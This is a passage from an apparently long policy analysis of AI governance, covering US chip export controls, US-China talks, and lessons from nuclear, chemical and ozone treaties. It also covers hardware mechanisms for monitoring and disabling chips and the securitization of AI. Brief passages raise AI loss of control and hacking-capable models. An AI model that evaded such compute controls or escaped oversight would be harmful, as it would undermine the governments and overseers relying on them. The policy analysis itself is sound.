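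The lead also can't make every Chinese model safe. Singer argues that a model can do catastrophic harm whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen, and that Chinese models would soon match the best American ones at hacking. Bessent himself has complained that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. Controls can delay such models, which gives banks and software companies time to repair their systems. Once the models exist, though, only their developers and the Chinese government can decide what tests they must pass before release. Caixin's columnist names these pre-release requirements as the next subject for the dialogue.

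The premise that safety requires China's cooperation is partly true. The United States can regulate American companies, protect its own networks and fund research without China's permission. It needs China's cooperation to get Chinese developers to test for dangerous abilities, or to have both countries slow down and each believe that the other has. How much this matters depends on how far behind China is. Bessent says that China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. Chinese models are much closer to American ones, because developers can make up for weaker hardware with better methods, rented computing power and time.

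### Trading chips for safety

If China wants chips, the United States could offer to loosen its export controls in exchange for a safety pact. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider such a deal. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and observes that they did not stop China from building powerful AI, so he thinks Americans should be open to giving them up.

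Singer supports the dialogue but rejects this bargain. He thinks any deal that trades chips for safety should be refused in 2026, as it was in 2024, and that a general détente in AI is neither realistic nor desirable. He would limit the talks to extreme risks that both governments already have their own reasons to reduce, so neither would need concessions from the other. His proposal is easier to carry out than Mallaby's, but it can only produce measures that each side already finds worthwhile, and a slowdown may not be one of them.

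Mallaby is right that the controls failed to prevent Chinese progress. But they could still have slowed it, and a delay of a year or two might be very valuable, so giving them up could still be a significant loss. It is also unclear whether China would offer much in return. Its companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to China's effort to build its own chips. Yet there is clearly demand for the best American hardware. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has provided Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The H200 may be a poor bargaining counter because it is a second-tier chip.

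The more serious difficulty is that China could break its side of the trade after the chips arrive. It could drop its safety commitments quickly, or keep them on paper while a laboratory ignored them. The United States couldn't take the chips back, and they would work for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% with the controls and no pact, 8% if the chips are delivered and the pact holds, and 12% if the chips are delivered and the pact collapses. The trade then lowers the expected risk only if the pact has a better than even chance of holding.

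Renting China computing power would change those odds, because the owner of a data center can cut off a customer. If a collapsed pact left the risk at 10.5% instead of 12%, the trade would be worth making if its chance of success were above one in five. Renting would also let the United States provide access in stages and see some of what the chips were doing. The remote-access rule of November 2026 blocked most such rentals, though the government could still license them. Officials had a good reason for the rule, since renting had become a way around the controls. But it leaves American negotiators with less that they can offer China and later revoke, unless they ask for exceptions.

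McGuire would probably answer that a willingness to bargain over export controls invites China to withhold cooperation until it gets concessions. That risk exists even if no deal is ever made. Mallaby could reply that refusing to bargain leaves the controls with no purpose except to keep China behind, which is what makes them look hostile. The two positions differ over how Beijing would respond to an offer, and no American government has publicly made one that would test this.

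### When the controls reach other countries

The AI Diffusion Rule showed that chip controls can strain relations with friendly governments. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it but added new license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there might end up elsewhere. Customers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian company building a data center in Malaysia therefore faces a license process that an American company building one there can avoid. This distinction makes enforcement easier but gives Malaysia reason to suspect that the United States has motives besides security.

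In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same legal tool to finished AI models, requiring licenses before Anthropic's two most advanced models could go to any foreign person, wherever that person was, including inside the United States. American export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status, and the term also covers foreign companies and governments. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, possibly because an online service cannot easily check its users' citizenship. Access later returned.

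There is a serious case for such an order. Chip controls affect who can build a powerful model, but a hacker only needs an account with a company that has built one. Singer wrote in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was among the models finding old software flaws, and Bessent had warned of large-scale attacks on American banks. If officials believe a model could help with such attacks, they may have to act before they can prove it. Users can recover from a few days or weeks without service, which may not be true of a bank after an attack. The order also showed that a government could close down a technology after its release, which Suleyman's definition of containment requires and few governments had shown they could do.

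The order burdened people who posed no danger, including some whose work makes models safer. As written, it covered the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, who are foreign persons. Locking out such testers removes a check on the models that worried the government, unless they get licenses quickly. Safety researchers elsewhere who studied the models through ordinary accounts would have had even less claim to an exception.

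The British academics Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski argue that the episode pushes other states toward building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. A hospital or ministry that depends on an American service has now lost it because of a decision in Washington in which its own government had no say, whereas nobody else can switch off a model that is already on its own computers.

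If many users moved to open-weight models, several safeguards would no longer cover them. A developer can watch for misuse of a model it hosts, suspend an account, or fix a flaw for every customer at once, but it cannot do any of this for copies that other people run. The order would then have weakened the companies' own controls to strengthen the government's. Some of the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, so a measure meant to protect American security could enlarge the market for China's AI.

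That outcome is plausible but hardly certain. A country can't build a frontier model quickly or cheaply, and many customers will accept some political risk to use the best one. Those who leave may have already been planning to for other reasons, such as price or privacy. A single interruption followed by restored access also does less damage than repeated ones. A good test would be whether allied governments changed their purchasing rules in the months after June and cited the shutdown as their reason.

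Much depends on whether allies can predict the next order. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for model weights, and the November rule abolished it. The category was controversial and the government never enforced it, but it set out in advance which models would need a license. Without it, a government that wants to restrict a model has to write a new rule or issue another order aimed at one company. Commerce could reduce the harm by announcing a standing exception for allied governments' testing bodies. Britain's institute already tests unreleased models, so letting it keep working on released ones during an emergency would add little risk. Its staff might also be the first to find out whether the emergency was real.

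## What nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties show about trade controls

American chip controls and talks with China on AI have coexisted for only a few years, too short a time to show whether governments can restrict a technology and also agree on rules for it. Governments have done both for decades with nuclear technology, chemicals and substances that damage the ozone layer.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Ozone |
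|---|---|---|---|
| Who faced restrictions | Countries that refused full inspection | Countries outside the treaty, and most buyers outside a suppliers' group | Countries outside the treaty that didn't meet its limits |
| Whether joining lifted them | Mostly | The treaty's own, yes; the suppliers' group's, no | Yes |
| Whether anyone could check compliance | Well at declared sites, poorly at secret ones | Well for declared stocks, poorly for hidden ones | Partly, from countries' own figures |
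| Membership | Nearly universal, without India, Israel and Pakistan; North Korea left | 193 countries, without Egypt, Israel and North Korea | Universal since 2009 |

### Nuclear supply and the right to peaceful technology

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, and every other member gives up nuclear weapons. Under Article III.2, members may supply nuclear material, or equipment designed for processing it, to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material is under safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge.

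The supply condition covered only the exported material, not the buyer's other nuclear work, so a country outside the treaty could run an inspected reactor next to a secret one. In May 1974 India, which had refused to join, exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on stricter rules, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered a secret weapons program in Iraq, an NPT member, the group made major sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear material.

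Countries outside the group object that a few dozen suppliers write rules for everyone else. The group's guidelines also call for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material, even to NPT members that have kept their commitments. Iran and other non-aligned states consider this a breach of Article IV. The suppliers reply that the article's right to peaceful nuclear energy depends on not seeking weapons and doesn't oblige anyone to sell a particular plant. The treaty supports both sides to some extent, since it never defines what exchange is "possible".

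Supply conditions probably did not create the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

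### Chemical export controls that outlasted the treaty

In the early 1980s, Iraq attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons made partly from ingredients bought from Western companies. Australia invited other exporting countries to coordinate their licensing, and fifteen of them met in Brussels in 1985. They became known as the Australia Group, which has since grown to more than 40 members. The group has no treaty, but its members agree on a common list of chemicals and equipment, and each decides for itself which exports to license.

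The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members. Article XI says members shall not maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention's obligations and impede peaceful trade in chemicals. Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and other non-aligned members argue that a country that has joined and opened its factories to inspectors shouldn't also face export controls from the Australia Group, which it doesn't belong to. They can cite a 1992 statement in which the group said it would review its controls with the aim of removing them for convention members in full compliance, but the controls are still in place.

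The Australia Group argues that a license requirement isn't a ban, that its members refuse few exports, and that Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids helping anyone make chemical weapons. A government can't keep that promise without knowing what its companies are selling. Syria is good evidence for the group's position. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over the stockpile it had declared, but investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again. If exporters had dropped every control on the day Syria joined, they would have been relying on a false declaration.

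The convention also has its own trade restriction, which does end when a country joins. Since 2000, members have been barred from trading a middle category of chemicals, those with both military and industrial uses, with non-members. The prospect of this ban helped bring in the United States. American chemical manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales, and the Senate approved the convention days before it took effect. Manufacturers were not the only group to influence the debate, but the ban gave them a reason to lobby for an arms treaty they might otherwise have opposed because of its inspections.

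### The ozone trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics factories. They destroy the ozone layer wherever people release them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to cutting CFC production and consumption. But a country that stayed out could benefit from those cuts without paying for its own, and could attract the factories that members were closing.

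The Montreal Protocol bans trade with non-members. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Paragraph 8 exempts any non-member that the members find to be in full compliance and that has submitted data to prove it. Brack, who studied the protocol's trade rules, reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether the ban was mainly meant to attract members or to stop factories from moving.

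South Korea's decision to join the Montreal Protocol in 1992 is the best evidence that the trade ban persuaded countries to join. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), South Korean factories supplied 36% of the ozone-depleting substances the country consumed in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching away from them to cost far more than the available aid. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the protocol allowed for later bans on goods containing CFCs or made with them.

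The ozone treaty's trade ban did not persuade China and India, which together had nearly 40% of the world's people and said they would join only with adequate financial help. Very few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before 1990, when members agreed to create a fund for them. It had $160 million for its first three years, plus another $80 million to cover China and India. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the ban from that of the money. It thinks the fund was critical to winning over China and India, and that once they had joined, the ban made joining the better choice for nearly every other country.

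Statistical studies give mixed evidence on whether the Montreal Protocol's trade ban led countries to join. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) used ratification dates to estimate whether one government's decision affected another's. According to *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2019), it found that, because of the ban, early members caused others to join. But *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg 2003) found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. These findings could both be right if governments responded to the total number of members rather than to what their main customers did. Even so, it would be unwise to give the ban more than part of the credit.

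A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so the number of early members matters. In an invented example, eleven countries all trade with each other. Cutting emissions costs each country 10 more than it gains from its own cuts, and each trading partner it loses costs it 2.

| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 0 |
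| 7 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 14 |
| 8 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |

Once eight other countries have joined, a country loses less by joining than by staying out, so the remaining countries follow. Below that tipping point, no country wants to join first. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by taking effect only after enough countries had ratified it. They also ran laboratory games in which players could link trade to a shared good. Groups tried the link more often when a single player could impose it, but it also failed more often. They tried it less often but did better overall when it required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point.

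The protocol's 46 initial members included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. This gave them another advantage, because outsiders had few other places to buy.

Checking compliance was harder than winning members. The protocol depended on countries' own figures, and by August 1997 only 113 of 161 had reported theirs for 1995. Smuggling became serious enough that members agreed in 1997 to license all imports and exports of the substances. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) describes members as still working to prevent illegal trade and fill gaps in atmospheric monitoring.

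### When a restriction works as an incentive

A restriction gives a country a reason to join an agreement only if joining ends the restriction. South Korea could protect its exports by signing. The Australia Group's controls gave no country a reason to join the chemical convention, because they stayed in place after countries joined. A restriction that applies to a named rival whatever it does may slow the rival down, but the rival can't remove it by behaving better. The restriction becomes an incentive if the government that imposed it offers to lift it in exchange for something.

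Several cases don't fit this rule well. The Australia Group kept its controls and almost every country joined the chemical convention anyway, so a permanent restriction doesn't necessarily keep countries from joining a treaty. CoCom fits even less well. The United States and its allies used this committee to withhold advanced technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It targeted a named rival, and its members didn't offer to lift the controls in return for arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union still negotiated the NPT and several treaties limiting their missiles.

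These cases show that unconditional controls can coexist with an agreement between rivals when both sides have their own reasons to want the agreement, but not that the controls helped. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. CoCom mostly withheld goods such as computers and machine tools, while the missile treaties limited weapons, but an AI treaty might well regulate the same chips that the United States now withholds.

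North Korea's case shows a different weakness, which is that an offer of trade can persuade a country to join a treaty without securing its compliance. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, after the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of selling it nuclear power reactors. It then delayed full inspections for years, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A supplier that wants lasting restraint has to make access depend on continued compliance and be able to check it.

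India gained access to nuclear trade without joining the NPT. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the full-inspection rule, although it had tested nuclear weapons. In return, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones and accepted inspections of the civilian ones. But countries that had given up nuclear weapons to qualify for the same trade could reasonably feel cheated.

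The ozone fund also suggests that a trade restriction has little effect on a country that can do without the goods or make its own. A ban can also be unnecessary. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to refrigerants that warm the climate, and its ban on trade with non-members doesn't begin until 2033. Yet 173 countries had ratified it by April 2026, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Haiti joins global effort against climate change* (2026). Some may have ratified because they expected the ban, but many were already receiving aid and had decades of experience with a regime that worked.

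Supply rules and agreements can reinforce each other when exporters can use inspections to determine whom they can safely supply, and the supplies give buyers a reason to admit inspectors. The NPT comes fairly close to this for ordinary reactors, but American chip controls on China do not.

### The proposed Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which became public in July 2025, Belfield (2024) proposes applying the nuclear arrangement to chips. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for countries' regulation of frontier AI and check whether countries met them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country until it was found compliant.

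Belfield would build this up in four phases. In the first, chipmakers and large buyers would record each advanced chip in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. In the second, auditors would track chips from owner to owner and make random checks. In the third, manufacturers would add security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location. Members would withhold chips from countries that stayed outside the agency only in the last phase.

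The chip market suits this plan better than the nuclear market did. Belfield reports that between 6 and 59 companies make each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while many steps in chip production depend on one to three. Those companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If these five agreed, outsiders would have almost nowhere to buy, so the agreement would need few members to pass its tipping point. Chips also go out of date quickly, which makes it hard for a country to stockpile them and then break its promises.

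Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and homegrown chip industries, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it for unfairly allowing some countries a powerful technology and denying it to others. It might also antagonize China, but Belfield answers that existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips and that the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

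But elsewhere in the paper, Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fear of espionage. If China can't join and no one will certify it from outside, the agreement would be an incentive for Saudi Arabia but a permanent restriction on China. The ozone treaty offers a possible solution in paragraph 8, since the agency could certify a non-member that admitted inspectors and met the standards. China would have to believe that an agency run by its rivals would judge it fairly, and the allies would have to be willing to sell it chips if it passed.

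### What hardware would have to prove

A country's promise to use chips safely is worth little if no one can check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about their use, and enforcing limits. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least developed.

| What a treaty would need | Mechanism | Readiness |
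|---|---|---|
| Find and inspect large data centers | Site visits, electricity use | Available now |
| Know who owns each chip | Registry | Near term |
| Know where each chip is | Timed replies to signals | Near term |
| Know how much computing a chip has done | Meter on the chip | Needs research |
| Know how a developer trained a model | Cryptographic record of the training | Needs research |
| Stop a chip after a violation | Off-switch that needs regular authorization | Needs research |
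| Require several governments to approve a training run | Shared cryptographic keys | Speculative |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. Belfield's first two phases need little more than a registry, audits and perhaps this location check, so governments could start them soon.

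Verifying that a country follows safety standards is much harder, because inspectors need to know what its chips are doing. Software can already recognize AI training in a cooperative data center with 95% accuracy, but no one has systematically tested it against people trying to hide their work. A developer could also split a large training run across several data centers to stay below the reporting threshold.

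Ansari cites estimates that meters and similar devices would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers had begun in April 2026, the devices would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Governments could insist on such devices because the chip industry is concentrated. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that concentration erodes by about 2032, and in the optimistic one by about 2036.

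The devices would not have to be tamper-proof. A government with a specialized laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. Ansari compares this with the IAEA's approach, which aims to make cheating detectable. A greater danger is that a government could secretly insert a weakness during manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

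Off-switches also raise a political problem that better engineering can't solve. The IAEA inspects reactors with the consent of the countries that own them and can't shut them down from abroad. Few governments would want to run hospitals or banks on chips that Washington could disable. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone disables a chip might make off-switches more acceptable, but no one has worked out the details.

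### Where the comparison breaks down

Smuggled chips are harder for border guards to detect than nuclear material, which is rare and gives off radiation. Advanced chips also have far more peaceful uses than enriched uranium, in medicine, science and ordinary business, so access to them is a powerful incentive but refusing it is harder to justify. Developing countries were reluctant to accept limits on refrigerants for a problem they had not caused, and they would have a similar complaint about AI. Belfield's agency would have a duty to share the benefits of AI as well as to police it, and the ozone fund suggests that this duty would need substantial funding.

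Complying with the ozone treaty became cheaper as companies found substitutes for CFCs, some of which cost less. A country that limited its AI development might instead give up more each year as the technology improved. The ozone negotiators also learned that a trade ban works only on things officials can identify. They dropped a proposed ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, because a circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent shows no trace of it. Software written with the help of a forbidden AI model would be at least as hard to recognize.

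The biggest difference is that people can copy a trained model. A country needs more fissile material for every bomb, but it could download an open-weight model without training anything. According to research that Ansari cites, adapting a model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train it. Developers can also use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which may stay below any treaty threshold. Running a powerful model for millions of users still takes many chips, so chip controls could limit how widely a country used a copied model. They would do much less to stop a small group from using it once.

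## National-security framing and global agreements

Governments joined the nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties partly because they saw a shared danger. But officials often present AI mainly as a matter of their own state's safety and power against rivals. Critics of this national-security framing fear that it crowds out global agreements. The framing can affect several layers of a containment program at once, because it influences which agencies take charge of AI and whom they will work with.

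### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of this process, which they called securitization, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority, usually a government, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts this claim. The issue then moves out of ordinary politics, and the government can use measures that people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

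Calling an issue securitized is not in itself a criticism, because the threat may be real. Security arguments about AI differ in whose survival is at stake. In national-security framing, AI threatens the United States because China may get ahead, so China is the danger. A security argument can instead be that AI threatens humanity because nobody can control it, in which case China faces the same danger and is a possible partner.

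If that framing crowds out global agreements, it should have four effects:

- Security agencies and a few allies replace the wider group of governments, scientists and companies at the table.
- Governments classify findings they would otherwise have shared.
- They rule out rivals as partners, whatever the subject.
- They judge agreements by relative advantage. A deal that cut one country's risk by two percentage points and its rival's by four would help both, but a government worried about its position might refuse it.

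The framing would also have to help cause the refusals. A government that already disliked international rules could use the language of security to justify its refusal.

### The renamed safety institutes

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose new duties included assessing rival countries' AI systems and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

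Those duties fit the predicted shift toward relative advantage. But when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He wanted lighter rules, and he associated security arguments with people who wanted stricter ones.

The institutes' names also changed more than their work did. The British institute still studies loss of control, as its 2026 findings on monitoring show. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that CAISI agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The international network of safety institutes that began work in 2024 had no Chinese member even when "safety" was still in its name.

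An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is better evidence of crowding out. According to Tanner and colleagues, it created a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST, the civilian standards agency that houses CAISI, is only consulted. Security agencies have therefore gained influence relative to a civilian one, and some of the results will be secret. The American government may still learn more than before, even if other governments and the public learn less.

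### American opposition to global rules

Three days before Kyle's announcement, the United States and Britain had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which about sixty countries, including China, supported. Britain objected that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal enough with national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning at the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Vance also accused authoritarian governments of using AI against other countries.

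Britain refused to sign because it wanted more attention to security, while Vance objected mainly to regulation. Neither refusal did much harm, because the declaration was nonbinding and barely addressed extreme risks. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China both signed a nonbinding declaration. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* describes the American position as support for voluntary coordination.

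The United States has resisted binding global rules on AI. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global framework and said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". In September, the United States asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI policy while its own officials were divided.

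The American position stood out more as the month went on. Twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body, but the United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that even Xi Jinping's position differs from Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

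After Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States was committed to dialogue but that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control".

The United States clearly opposes global rules, but it is much less certain that national-security framing caused this opposition. Helberg's argument was about economic growth, and Kratsios's was about who should have authority over AI. A government that cared only about growth and sovereignty, and did not fear China, could have made the same arguments.

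### What the policy texts show

Governments may also fail to agree because they mean different things by the same words. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

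They moved a 15-word window along each text and counted how often each pair of terms appeared in it together. They then scored each pair by how much more often this happened than chance would predict. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the terms always appear together. From these links they built a network of terms for each government and measured which terms were most central.

| | Term most closely linked with "safety" | What the government regulates, according to Guo and Zhang |
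|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.52) | A product that needs certification |
| United States | Robustness (0.38) | A system that has to work reliably |
| China | Stability (0.24) | A service that must not disturb social order |

Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it obstructs coordination even between governments that want it. The Chinese result comes partly from language, since the word *anquan* means both safety and security.

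The study only weakly supports the idea of crowding out. Guo and Zhang argue that rivalry alone can't explain the differences, and if they are right, dropping national-security language would not remove those differences. They also don't compare texts from before and after governments began to treat AI as a security issue. Their American texts include Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so the results don't describe current policy well. They acknowledge that officials may not enforce what the texts say.

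The American result is also fragile, because it apparently depends on a single mention of "robustness". The word appears in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, and one mention normally falls into 15 windows, since the 15-word window moves along the text one word at a time. The European link with "health" is much firmer because it comes from at least 65 mentions.

### The argument that racing requires deregulation

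Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues more directly against the way governments and companies invoke national security. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government in 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". This belief discourages domestic regulation and leaves governments with only non-binding international declarations. Each country drops its safeguards for fear of falling behind, which makes all of them less safe.

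Sacrificing safeguards for speed makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, if regulation slows companies down, and if being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. Abiri disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and research has generally found that environmental regulation does little harm to competitiveness. Unregulated AI would also give a country's enemies better tools for information warfare and, later, for making biological weapons. In the long run, racing countries might deploy systems that nobody could control.

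The shrinking gap is good evidence that a lead may not last, though public test scores don't show who is ahead in secret military work. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little by racing, and its own safety rules protect it only until someone builds an equally dangerous model elsewhere. This makes an international agreement more valuable and a purely national law less so. The environmental research is less persuasive here, because a few months' delay matters more to a company that expects AI to speed up its own research than to a car factory.

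Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who prefer simple stories. If that is right, national security is partly a pretext, and the same people would find another argument if they couldn't use it. Helberg's appeal to opportunity may be one such argument. Abiri doesn't object to treating AI as a security issue, and mainly argues that deregulation makes countries less secure.

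### When security fears lead to restraint

Rivals have often negotiated out of fear. Fear helped produce the Cold War missile treaties, and the American case for the US–China incident channel rested on threats to national security.

A security setting can also bring more people into a discussion. On September 23, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face and the researcher Yoshua Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in a session on AI and international security. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's warning to the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". The session widened the discussion, while crowding out would predict that it would narrow, though a briefing is far from an agreement. Altman was describing a danger to everyone, which rival states can discuss more easily than a danger that one of them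 poses to another.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further and base restraint entirely on self-interest. They argue that a state with sole control of an AI far more capable than people could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of one could endanger them all. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop such a project before it succeeds. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb the data centers. A government that expects this has less reason to try for dominance.

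Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they want governments to clarify which projects would provoke which response, build data centers away from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They also want states to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, a goal that even hostile governments share an interest in.

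The proposal makes a good case that restraint doesn't require trust. But this kind of deterrence works only if governments can tell when a rival is getting close to a decisive advance, and AI research is much harder to observe than a missile silo. Such an advance might come from a better method running on existing computers. If AI sped up its own development, rivals might have very little time to respond. A government could also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and start a war over it. The best protection against such mistakes is shared information, which security agencies tend to withhold.

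### What the UN achieved without American support

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI, although the United States voted against it. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which published its first report in July. That month the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where all 193 member states had a seat. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

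The UN therefore gained a common summary of the evidence and a place to discuss it, but no rules. The panel's chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicize the evidence. The dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session, in New York in May 2027. When Tanner and colleagues held a discussion with policy specialists in July, several called the Geneva meeting a partial success, and some valued the influence it gave to poorer countries. Others found it abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging humanity to govern AI "before it governs us" when he addressed the Assembly that month.

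American opposition is only part of the explanation for this modest result. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack their own computers, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments worry more about having too little AI than about AI being dangerous. Even with full American support, they might not have made safety rules their priority.

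But American opposition does limit what a UN agreement could accomplish. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Safety rules accepted by every country except the United States would not cover about 75% of that computing power. An agreement between only the United States and China would cover about 90% of it.

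### Small deals or rival clubs

National-security framing may therefore favor small bilateral deals on shared threats over broad common rules. Kratsios endorsed talks with China and ruled out global governance in the same post, which fits this pattern well. The other arrangements of 2026 fit it less well.

| Arrangement | Countries or members | Subject | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | 2 | AI risks, benefits and incidents | To keep talking and set up an incident channel |
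| Pax Silica, led by the United States | 24 | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths | A nonbinding declaration |
| AI opportunity statement, led by the United States | 35 | Economic growth through AI | A joint statement |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, led by China | 29 | AI cooperation and development | To establish the organization |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 | AI governance in general | To meet again in 2027 |

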